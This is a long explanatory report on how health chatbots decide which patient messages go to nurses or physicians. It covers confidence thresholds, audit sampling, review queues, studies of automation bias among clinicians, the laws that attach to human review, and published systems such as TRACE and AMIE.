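A clinic that relies on reviewed drafts to set its threshold also tends to lower it. If nurses find that drafts scoring 85 to 89 are nearly always right, the clinic has a good reason to lower the threshold from 90 to 85. But the review queue can't show whether the threshold should be raised, because nobody has checked the answers that scored above 90.

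A staff shortage adds to the pressure to lower the threshold. With the old model's scores, lowering it from 90 to 80 would immediately save staff 100 reviews per 1,000 messages, but 30 more errors would reach patients without anyone at the clinic seeing them. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a health service lowering its threshold because of a staff shortage, but services rarely publish their thresholds, so a case would be hard to find.

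### Checking a random sample

To find wrong answers that the chatbot gave with high confidence, staff should review a random sample of the answers that went straight to patients, because patients won't complain about a wrong answer that sounded right.

The rule of three, which called for 30,000 checks of dose answers, also gives the sample size here. If a fraction r of the answers are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain no errors is

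(1 − r)ⁿ

For small r, this falls to 5% when n × r is about 3, which is where the rule's limit of 3/n comes from. At four minutes a review, the work adds up as follows:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free answers needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 200 hours |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 2,000 hours |

Staff will often find a few errors, which raises the upper limit on the error rate. One error in 300 supports a rate below about 1.6%, and two support a rate below about 2.1%.

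Most services could manage 300 reviews a month. Noora Health's platform receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month, so 300 reviews would cover well under 1% of them, while 30,000 would cover more than half. Staff also have to restart the count whenever the model changes. If the supplier updates it every three months, they would need to review about 333 answers a day, or 22 hours of work, to reach 30,000 before the next update.

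A sample that is large enough for the whole service can be too small for one group. In the example with two groups, a random sample of 300 sent answers would include only about 56 from group B. Even if all 56 were right, the clinic could rule out only an error rate above about 5% for those patients. It needs a separate sample of 300 from group B to rule out a rate above 1%.

Random samples are also slow to reveal a bad update. In the invented example, the error rate among answers sent rises from 4.7% to 7.4%, so a sample of 300 would contain about 14 errors before the update and 22 after it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The fixed set of test questions is better for detecting a bad update because both versions answer the same questions. But the random sample can reveal problems with patients' messages that the test set doesn't cover.

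These limits hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong answer. If she misses half of them, finding no errors in 300 answers is evidence only that the error rate is below about 2%.

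## What happens after an answer is sent to a person?

After a chatbot escalates a message, someone has to read it in time, notice what is wrong with the chatbot's draft and get a correct reply to the patient. A good confidence score is of little use if any of these steps fails.

### Waiting

An escalated message joins a queue, and queues grow long well before staff are fully occupied. Suppose one nurse reviews drafts in the order they arrive, at four minutes each on average, so she can handle 15 an hour. Messages arrive at random and some take much longer than others. If reviews fill a share ρ of her time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she opens a message:

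wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × 4 minutes

| Escalations per hour | Share of her time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 76 minutes |

Increasing escalations from 12 to 13.5 an hour more than doubles the wait. A clinic that raises its threshold to catch a few more errors also delays the patients who were already going to a nurse. A fixed cost of $5 per review doesn't account for this delay.

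Nights and weekends matter more. A clinic that opens from eight to five on weekdays has staff for 45 of the week's 168 hours. If messages arrived evenly through the week, 73% of escalations would come in while the clinic was closed, and those patients would wait almost 20 hours on average before it even opened. A parent who wrote at six on Friday evening would wait 62 hours.

Few services publish how often their escalations go unanswered. CataractBot is an exception, and its staff never verified a quarter of the answers to logistical questions. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, where 80% of ordinary patient messages received no response. This doesn't mean that 80% of questions went unanswered, because many messages to a doctor need no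 reply ("thanks, feeling better") and staff may have phoned some of the patients.

### What the patient hears meanwhile

Most services send a holding message such as "Thank you, a member of our team will be in touch." This doesn't tell the patient that nobody has read her question yet, or when someone will. A patient who is used to getting answers from the chatbot within seconds may take an hour's silence to mean that her problem isn't urgent. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* notes that patients already expect prompt replies from their doctors through online portals.

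A more useful message for the parent writing on Friday evening would be: "Nobody has read your message yet. A nurse will read it after 8 a.m. on Monday. If your baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38°C or higher, get medical help now." The last sentence gives the parent a red-flag rule she can apply herself, even if the chatbot never asked for the baby's age.

The clinic could instead send the draft at once and mark it "unverified", as CataractBot does with every answer. This is riskier when a threshold has picked out the doubtful drafts. In the earlier example, 60 of the 150 drafts below the threshold were wrong, so sending all 150 with a warning would give 60 patients a wrong answer before a nurse had checked it. That may be acceptable for a question about parking, where a late correction does little harm, but it makes no sense for a question about a dose, because the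 patient may have taken the tablet by the time the correction arrives.

### Who reads the message, and how fast

The first reader is often a medical assistant or care coordinator rather than a doctor or nurse. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, these staff typically review patients' messages before anyone routes them to a physician. The practices with the worst backlogs, which serve poorer areas with too few primary care doctors, are frequently short of these staff too. If a chatbot escalates a question about a blood thinner to a care coordinator, the question enters a second queue, because the coordinator still has to find someone qualified to answer it.

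Doctors have little time for each message. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a primary care physician's typical load at about 150 inbox messages a day, which take an hour and a half and often run past clinic hours. That averages 36 seconds per message. Some messages need only a glance, so real questions must get more time than that, but a clinic that plans on four minutes per review should check that its doctors have that long.

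Evidence is mixed on whether attaching the chatbot's draft saves staff time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, apparently about the same New York study, reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply but notes that reviewing and editing the drafts may offset it. The software also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look through. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

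The New York clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts overall, although use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its prompts. This low use casts some doubt on the experiments on automation bias below, since a nurse who ignores a draft can't be misled by it, but an ignored draft also saves the clinic no time.

A proper review of a draft reply includes checking who asked the question. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues of GPT-4 on messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4 detected 76% of the messages written by a parent or another adult. When it missed one, a reviewer who checked only the medical facts could send a parent a reply meant for the teenager.

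A reply's tone is little help in finding errors. In another study in the same review, by Kaur and colleagues, health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies as more empathetic and readable than real doctors' replies, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

### Four planted errors

The closest experiment to a nurse reviewing escalated drafts comes from Biro and colleagues (2025), who recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, could edit them, and then "sent" the replies in a simulation. The researchers had made sure that four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were:

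- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% of the 20 sent the draft unchanged. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

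Of the same physicians, nineteen found the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A clinic that surveyed its reviewers would have been reassured that review was working.

A careful reader could catch the misspelling and the faulty vaccine advice by reading the draft, but the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were missing from it. To notice those omissions, the physician had to read the patient's message and work out the problem herself, which is the work the draft was supposed to save her.

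If a clinic's reviewers also missed two-thirds of wrong drafts, escalation would achieve little. In the running example, the reviewer would correct only 20 of the 60 wrong drafts in her queue, and 80 of the 100 wrong answers would still reach patients.

The result also changes where the threshold should be. With the same invented costs as before, Chow's rule still gives 0.9997 for doses, but it now gives 0.70 for appointments, because a reviewer who misses most mistakes is less often worth the $5. A poor reviewer is therefore a reason to escalate fewer trivial questions and to find a better reviewer for the dangerous ones.

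The study included only 20 physicians, so although 65% of them missed one error, the rate among physicians in general could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. All of them worked with drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch. It was also a simulation, so they had no real patient to worry about.

It is less clear whether reviewers in a threshold system would do better. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most drafts were fine. In their study, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were wrong. In the running example, 40% of the escalated drafts are wrong, and the nurse knows that each one had a low confidence score, which should keep her more alert. But she may review 100 drafts every day, rather than 18, which could make her less alert.

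A clinic can measure what share of wrong drafts its reviewers catch by planting some in the review queue, as long as the software blocks them from reaching patients. If reviewers caught 40 out of 60 planted errors, the true share would probably be between 54% and 77%. This estimate is rough, but far better than assuming that reviewers catch every error.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

Automation bias also affects specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

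Experience therefore helps, but not enough to rely on. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more to software when its output is harder to check. If so, reviewers will catch wrong clinic hours more easily than a mistake about how two drugs interact, even though the drug mistake does more harm.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found more encouraging overall results with a different procedure. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from a system that cites medical documents, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong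 ones.

When a physician had been right and the software was wrong, she kept her own answer 64.6% of the time. But this depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the software's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, software wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

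The second row matters for clinics that attach the relevant page of a leaflet to each draft. The citation is meant to make checking easier, but physicians who decided that it supported a wrong answer usually abandoned a correct answer of their own. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting citations at random, so the wrong answers with a plausible citation may have been more convincing even without it.

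Answering first may have protected these physicians, since they could compare the software's answer with their own. Nobody tested this, and the two studies differ in many other ways. A clinic could try having nurses answer first on its riskiest topics by hiding the chatbot's draft until the nurse has written a line of advice. This takes longer, so it suits 40 dose questions a day better than 300 mixed ones.

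One real-world trial found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the chatbot prepared patients for a specialist consultation. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. That is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about errors, because the notes could look alike overall even if a doctor occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion. These doctors also had the patient in front of them, unlike a nurse working through a queue of texts.

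### When reviewers disagree

Even careful reviewers won't always agree on which drafts are wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged language models' short answers to medical questions. Agreement between pairs of physicians averaged 0.612 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate to substantial agreement, but the physicians could see a reference answer for each question, which a nurse with a patient's message doesn't have.

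A clinic's count of "errors caught" depends partly on who is reviewing. If one nurse corrects 40% of the drafts in her queue and another corrects 20%, the second may be careless or the first may be rewriting good answers. Having both review the same 50 drafts would help show which is happening.

The physicians could also decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and they did so more often on questions they considered harder. Seven of the nine language models that judged the same answers declined at most 0.51% of the time. A review screen should let staff decline too. If the only buttons are "approve" and "edit", a nurse who isn't sure about a drug interaction will probably approve a draft that looks right.

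### Does showing the score help?

The clinic has to decide whether the reviewer sees the chatbot's confidence score. Seeing it could lead her to check low-scoring answers more carefully but neglect high-scoring ones.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people, more like patients than nurses, on medical questions. Some had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. *I'm Not Sure, But* attributes the improvement to less overreliance on the system. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. If this carries over to real patients, a clinic that sends an unverified draft should state the doubt plainly at the start of the message.

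For physicians, the most encouraging result comes from a 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

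That result supports giving reviewers some extra information, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's own stated confidence would work. Each case rating was an average from three language models of different families. The treatment group saw both the benchmark figure and the case ratings, so either might have made the difference.

Experts can accept a model's wrong answer even when they see its uncertainty score. In a smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts reviewed blood cell images alongside a model's classification and uncertainty score. When the classification was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. All five experts saw the scores from the start, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed more often without them.

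In a threshold system, the effect of showing the score probably depends on why the message is in the queue. If a low score put it there, the score can still be useful. With the old model in the invented update example, 60% of drafts scoring below 80 were wrong, compared with 30% of those scoring 80 to 89, so the nurse would know to spend more time on the lower-scoring drafts. But if a red-flag or topic rule sent a dose question to the pharmacist, the draft may have a score of 98%. Seeing that score could lead her to trust the kind of answer that the clinic decided not to trust. It would be safer to show scores when a low score sent the message to staff and hide them when a rule did.

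### What prescribers say they want

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes medicines without a clinician's approval, as Utah is now piloting for some prescription renewals. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Most worked for one university-affiliated hospital system.

Surveyed clinicians reported how far "calibrated confidence-based escalation" affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing. Two-thirds (67.4%) chose the strongest option, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. They would not necessarily permit it with one, because a clinician who opposes all AI prescribing could truthfully choose the same option, and many respondents held that view. Support for new prescriptions without a clinician's approval was at or below 5%, and even for refills of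 low-risk medicines for uncomplicated patients it was only 23.5%.

The clinicians also rated the safety of two systems on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as having no escalation. They gave calibrated escalation an average of 3.71 and uncalibrated escalation 2.06, so they considered escalation based on poorly calibrated confidence scores less safe than none.

Respondents may have had a good reason, since a bad score can falsely reassure staff. But the question barely explained what "calibrated" meant. The survey defined calibrated escalation as a mechanism that halts the AI and sends a case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold, which describes uncalibrated escalation equally well. Some respondents may have taken "uncalibrated" to mean broken, although a badly calibrated score can still be useful for routing cases.

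The survey asked respondents what they wanted to see on the review screen in two situations. When the AI lacked confidence because several drugs were equally defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options with relative confidence values, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data, with no recommendation. When the AI's training data included few similar patients, the share who wanted no recommendation rose to 46.9%, and the share who wanted the options fell to 36.9%.

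Hiding the recommendation in the second situation is sensible, because the model has no good basis for one and seeing it could bias the reviewer. This requires software that can tell the two situations apart, and a single confidence score isn't enough because it may be 60% in both.

The format clinicians prefer may not be the one that helps them most. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which the format of a model's explanation affected how 101 US radiologists used its advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved their results most, while a differential diagnosis, which lists several possible conditions, carried a higher risk that they would follow wrong advice. Most of the prescribers asked for a list of options, although choosing between drugs is a different task from naming a disease on a scan.

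The survey collected opinions throughout. It didn't measure whether any patient was safer or whether any clinician caught more errors.

### Who is responsible

Only 5.3% of the prescribers thought the AI company should be primarily responsible for setting the threshold. A combined 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body, though no single option won a majority. Vendors of health chatbots still suggest default thresholds, and a clinic that keeps the default is in effect letting the company choose.

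LaRocco and colleagues then described a serious drug reaction after an AI prescription and asked the prescribers to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. They assigned more responsibility to organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and patient, whether or not the AI had escalated the case. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with it. The prescribers assigned the reviewing clinician 0.16 points less responsibility when the AI had reported high rather than low confidence.

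That difference is too small to support the paper's claim that clinicians would accept liability only when the system let them make a decision under acknowledged uncertainty. The written comments suggest more reluctance. One respondent would never want to use AI if the clinician could be held responsible at all, and another wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

Their worry is reasonable, because a nurse who approves 100 drafts in a shift puts her name to all of them, while the clinic decides how many minutes she gets for each and the software determines which ones she sees. LaRocco and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents would still accept responsibility if they had less time with a case than they wanted, as is usual with a busy inbox.

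### What the law attaches to review

In California, a clinic doesn't have to tell a patient that AI generated a message if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. Without that review, AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires the message to include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information.

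A chatbot with a threshold must therefore include the notice in answers it sends automatically, but not in escalated answers that the right person has reviewed. Approval by an unlicensed care coordinator wouldn't be enough. The exemption is based on the assumption that review makes the notice unnecessary, and Biro and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that. Most of the physicians in their study would have sent the ketoacidosis reply to the child's parents, and the law wouldn't have required a notice.

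AB 3030 also does not cover administrative matters such as appointment scheduling and billing. A chatbot can therefore send a patient the wrong time for her operation without a notice that AI wrote the message, even if she uses that time to decide when to stop eating.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch, so a clinic could train its nurses about automation bias and never measure whether they still miss two-thirds of the errors.

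These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. A chatbot that only books appointments would probably fall into neither category.

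In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published new guidance on clinical decision support. LaRocco and colleagues write that it distinguishes more clearly between software that counts as a medical device and software that doesn't, and that autonomous agents count as devices. Under the statute behind the guidance, decision support software can be excluded from device regulation only if it is meant for health professionals and lets them review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation.

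Software that drafts medical replies for a nurse might qualify for this exemption, but the same software can't use it when answering patients directly. A chatbot that sends its confident answers to patients and escalates the others could therefore qualify for some replies and not the rest. The exemption depends on whether the nurse is able to check the basis of the advice, but the statute doesn't require her employer to give her time to do so. The statute separately excludes software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling.

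## How do tested systems decide which cases go to staff?

A chatbot can send a message to staff because its confidence in its answer is low or because the message describes something dangerous. Most of the systems with detailed published results check messages for signs of danger, and some send every case to a person. None relies mainly on the model's confidence.

### Rules that clinicians write

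*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* describes TRACE, the system that replaced Noora Health's first triage prompt in June 2026. A language model translates each message into English and lists the symptoms in it, using a vocabulary that clinicians compiled. The vocabulary maps 745 of patients' phrases to 184 symptoms, so that "fits" and "jhatkay" both become "seizure". The model also notes details such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.

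Ordinary software then checks the symptoms and details against 231 rules, also written by clinicians. A seizure always counts as an emergency. Burning urination during pregnancy counts only if the woman also has a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts only from the second trimester.

The system uses only the rules, not a confidence score, to decide which cases go to staff. If the model is only fairly sure that a woman means "seizure", the system still applies the rules as if the seizure were certain.

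Noora Health tested TRACE on 427 real messages, 147 of which its clinicians judged to be emergencies. The main measure was recall, the share of emergencies that a system flags. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies flagged | Emergencies missed | False alarms among the other 280 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: language model with a list of danger signs | 83 of 147 (56.5%) | 64 | 44 |
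| Language model that applies the new rules itself | 123 of 147 (83.7%) | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | 119 of 147 (81.0%) | 28 | 73 |

Compared with the old system, TRACE caught 36 more emergencies and raised 29 more false alarms, which is a good trade-off in maternity care. A language model that applied the rules directly did about as well as TRACE, so most of the gain came from the rules.

Separating the two steps also lets staff find out why a message was mishandled. In one case from an earlier round of testing, a pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure was 167. The model correctly listed severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she wasn't one of them. The clinicians' remedy is to widen the rule, but staff would have no similar rule to correct if a model simply gave a wrong answer with 97% confidence.

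TRACE still missed 19% of the emergencies in the test. Its rules can't catch a symptom that isn't in the vocabulary, and many depend on details that the patient may leave out or that her stored profile may have wrong. TRACE doesn't ask her for the missing details, although Noora Health trains its nurses to do so.

Noora Health considered training a model on its labelled messages instead, but decided against it because clinicians couldn't read or edit a medical policy inside the model, and every change to the policy would require more training. The paper lists no other discarded alternative. It doesn't discuss a confidence threshold, so TRACE is not evidence that Noora Health tried one and found it inadequate.

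### TRACE in daily use

Since June, TRACE has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked about 5,080 of those flags (17.8%) as over-escalations.

That figure is surprisingly low, since 38% of the flags in the test were false alarms. Emergencies made up a third of the test messages but are almost certainly rarer in daily use, which usually makes false alarms a larger share of flags. The routine messages may be easier to recognise than the ones in the test, but nurses may also leave some wrong flags uncorrected. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* warns that nurses can make mistakes under time pressure, and Noora Health plans to check their corrections.

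Nurses didn't report missing more emergencies than before, but the paper doesn't include a count of missed emergencies. If even 1% of the 123,886 messages that TRACE didn't flag were emergencies, it would have missed about 1,239.

When TRACE misses an emergency at Noora Health, a nurse still sees the message, because nurses answer the messages and TRACE only marks the urgent ones. The woman who sent it may wait longer than she should. A chatbot that answered every unflagged message itself would have sent automatic replies to all 28 missed emergencies in the test. An operator that uses the same rules without nurses to answer the messages therefore takes a much larger risk than Noora Health does.

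TRACE is cheap to run, at 0.093 cents a message, not counting translation, compared with 0.060 cents when the language model applies the rules itself. For 50,000 messages a month, that is about $47 instead of $30. The $17 difference is less than the price of four reviews at $5 each, though Noora Health calls the extra cost an obstacle as it grows. The clinicians' time matters more, because they wrote the rules after studying patients' messages at length and have added 48 since June.

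### A threshold that escalates high scores

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, built by a partnership that includes Carnegie Mellon University. The chatbot uses numeric thresholds, which the paper publishes, but they don't measure confidence.

Before the language model writes anything, simpler software searches the message for fixed phrases such as "can't breathe". If it finds none, it scores how similar the message is in meaning to 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A score above 0.50 counts as an emergency, and one above 0.30 means the woman needs care the same day. Everything else goes to the language model, which can still escalate while it drafts the answer.

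In this system, a high similarity score triggers escalation, whereas a confidence threshold escalates cases with low scores. The similarity score also doesn't indicate whether the chatbot's answer will be right. A question about foods that contain iron would score low and get an automatic answer, even if that answer recommended something unsafe in pregnancy.

The partners wrote 150 patient profiles and turned them into questions to test the chatbot:

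| Correct response | Questions | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now | 45 | 43 (95.6%) |
| Care the same day | 45 | 35 (77.8%) |
| Ordinary answer | 60 | 9 (15.0%) |

Altogether it caught 78 of the 90 urgent cases (86.7%), and most of those it missed were less urgent. This figure isn't comparable with TRACE's 81%, because Noora Health used real patient messages, while these questions came from profiles that already contained the relevant symptoms.

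Jha and colleagues also ran the chatbot on 781 real questions. It gave a fixed reply to only 17, treating four as emergencies and refusing 13 as outside its scope. Three maternal health experts agreed with all four emergency replies, and the paper reports no missed emergencies (false negatives). But the experts checked only those 17 questions, so they couldn't have found an emergency among the other 764. The chatbot also missed a possible emergency in one of the 13 questions it refused, where a woman had vaguely described a pain.

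The chatbot also doesn't hand these cases to staff, but sends a fixed message telling the woman to seek care. This takes none of the operator's time, but she has to arrange and pay for the journey herself, and nobody checks whether she went. In the version tested, the fixed messages were in English only, though many users write in Hindi or Assamese. A woman who gets ordinary advice in her own language could therefore get the urgent instruction to seek care in a language she doesn't read. Jha and colleagues concluded that the messages need translating.

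### A physician approves every case

A clinic doesn't have to choose which cases go to staff if staff review all of them. Staff review CataractBot's answers after it sends them, while g-AMIE, a research system from Google, waits for a physician's approval.

AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that interviews patients but must not give them individual advice. A second program checks each reply and rewrites it if it contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. After the interview, the system writes a case note and a draft message for the patient. A physician reads both, and the conversation if she wishes, then approves the message, edits it or arranges a follow-up consultation.

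Confidence has a small role in AMIE, which stops asking questions when it is confident enough in its diagnosis or the conversation reaches a length limit. A high confidence score can't keep a case from the physician, but it can end the questions too early and leave the physician with too little information. In the test, AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the case writers considered important. Two groups of clinicians under the same restrictions asked about 40% and 52%.

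Physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 invented cases in which actors played the patients. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study.

A confidence threshold could save much more time than that. Suppose a clinic has 100 consultations a day and each takes a physician 20 minutes, or 33 hours in all. Reviewing AMIE's work on every case would take 20 hours. Reviewing only the 15 cases in which AMIE was least confident would take three hours, but the other 85 patients would get advice that no physician had seen.

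The review also helped less than one would hope. Physicians' edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Independent physicians rated the reviewers' final decisions as good in only half the cases, often because the reviewer hadn't edited the notes appropriately. However, Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers reliably corrected statements AMIE had invented, and they suspect that the usual standards for judging a doctor's notes may not suit notes written by software. Still, having a physician approve every case doesn't ensure that every error is corrected, as the experiments on automation bias also suggest.

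On the telehealth platform Alan, a general practitioner must rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. High-risk conversations never go to Mo. Requiring a doctor to be available limits how many patients such a service can take.

ASHABot comes closer to escalation by confidence. It answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Vedadi and colleagues describe this as human oversight that starts when confidence is low, but they give no threshold. Health workers may also be better placed than patients to notice a bad answer.

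### A physician watches every conversation

Google's next study used real patients and even closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults before urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. This time it told patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched each conversation live over a video call and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

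The physician was to stop the conversation if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation might lead to medical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The model's confidence wasn't among the criteria.

No physician stopped a conversation, but physicians spoke to the patient on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

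None of the 100 conversations was stopped, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the true rate. At that limit, a service with 2,000 conversations a day would have about 60 that needed stopping. The patients were also at lower risk than most, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone who came about their mental health. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in an ordinary clinic.

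Live supervision takes far too much physician time for routine use, because one physician watches one patient for the whole conversation, and the patient then sees another physician anyway. It makes sense as a precaution in a first study with real patients.

As AMIE talks to a patient, it keeps an internal list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Brodeur and colleagues also found that its confidence rose as a conversation went on but wasn't associated with whether its diagnoses were right. A clinic that let AMIE give advice once its confidence passed a threshold might therefore have selected long conversations instead of correct diagnoses.

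This result is discouraging, given that the best recent models separate right from wrong exam answers fairly well. It is also tentative. The analysis covers 98 patients, too few to rule out a modest relationship, and another language model extracted the probabilities and judged which diagnoses were correct. The researchers also switched AMIE to a faster model halfway through the study. But the study tested real patients describing their own symptoms, which are the conditions a threshold would have to work under.

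### Risk instead of doubt

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models act as a nurse, a physician and a specialist and review a case in up to three tiers. Each model gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that level, its reasoning, and a recommendation for or against escalation. If any model recommends escalation, the system proposes sending the case to the next tier, which can accept or refuse it. A model's confidence may influence its recommendation, but the escalation rule contains no confidence threshold.

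The system can also flag a case for a human clinician. The model's confidence was often higher in flagged cases, and most of those with confidence above 90% had been rated high or critical risk.

This is reasonable because a case can be urgent even when the model's confidence score is high. A rule that escalated only cases scoring below 90% would keep these high-risk cases from a doctor.

The score refers to the risk level and not to advice for a patient, so the result doesn't mean that confident answers are more likely to be wrong. But it shows how an operator could go wrong by applying one threshold to whatever score the software produces, because staff are needed both when confidence in an answer is low and when confidence that a patient is in danger is high.

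There is little evidence that the design protects patients. It beat other arrangements of language models on four of five safety tests, but none of the tests involved patients. It scored 62% on the triage test, in which models must follow given ethical principles when allocating care. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. This shows that the feedback was useful, but not that the system requested it in the right cases.

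Removing the models in the first tier reduced safety most, and putting the strongest models there worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. If the first reviewer wrongly approves a case, the experts above never see it. This may be useful to clinics that put a less expert reviewer first by having a medical assistant read escalated messages, though human staff may not behave like language models.

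### Review for a trial period

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews certain prescriptions, reduces physician review over time. Under the plan announced in January 2026, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software could renew prescriptions in that class without a physician.

A trial period is much cheaper than permanent review, and it gives physicians a chance to find common errors. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. Even if all 250 renewals were right, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, continuing to review each renewal for $5 would save money if a wrong renewal cost more than about $420 on average.

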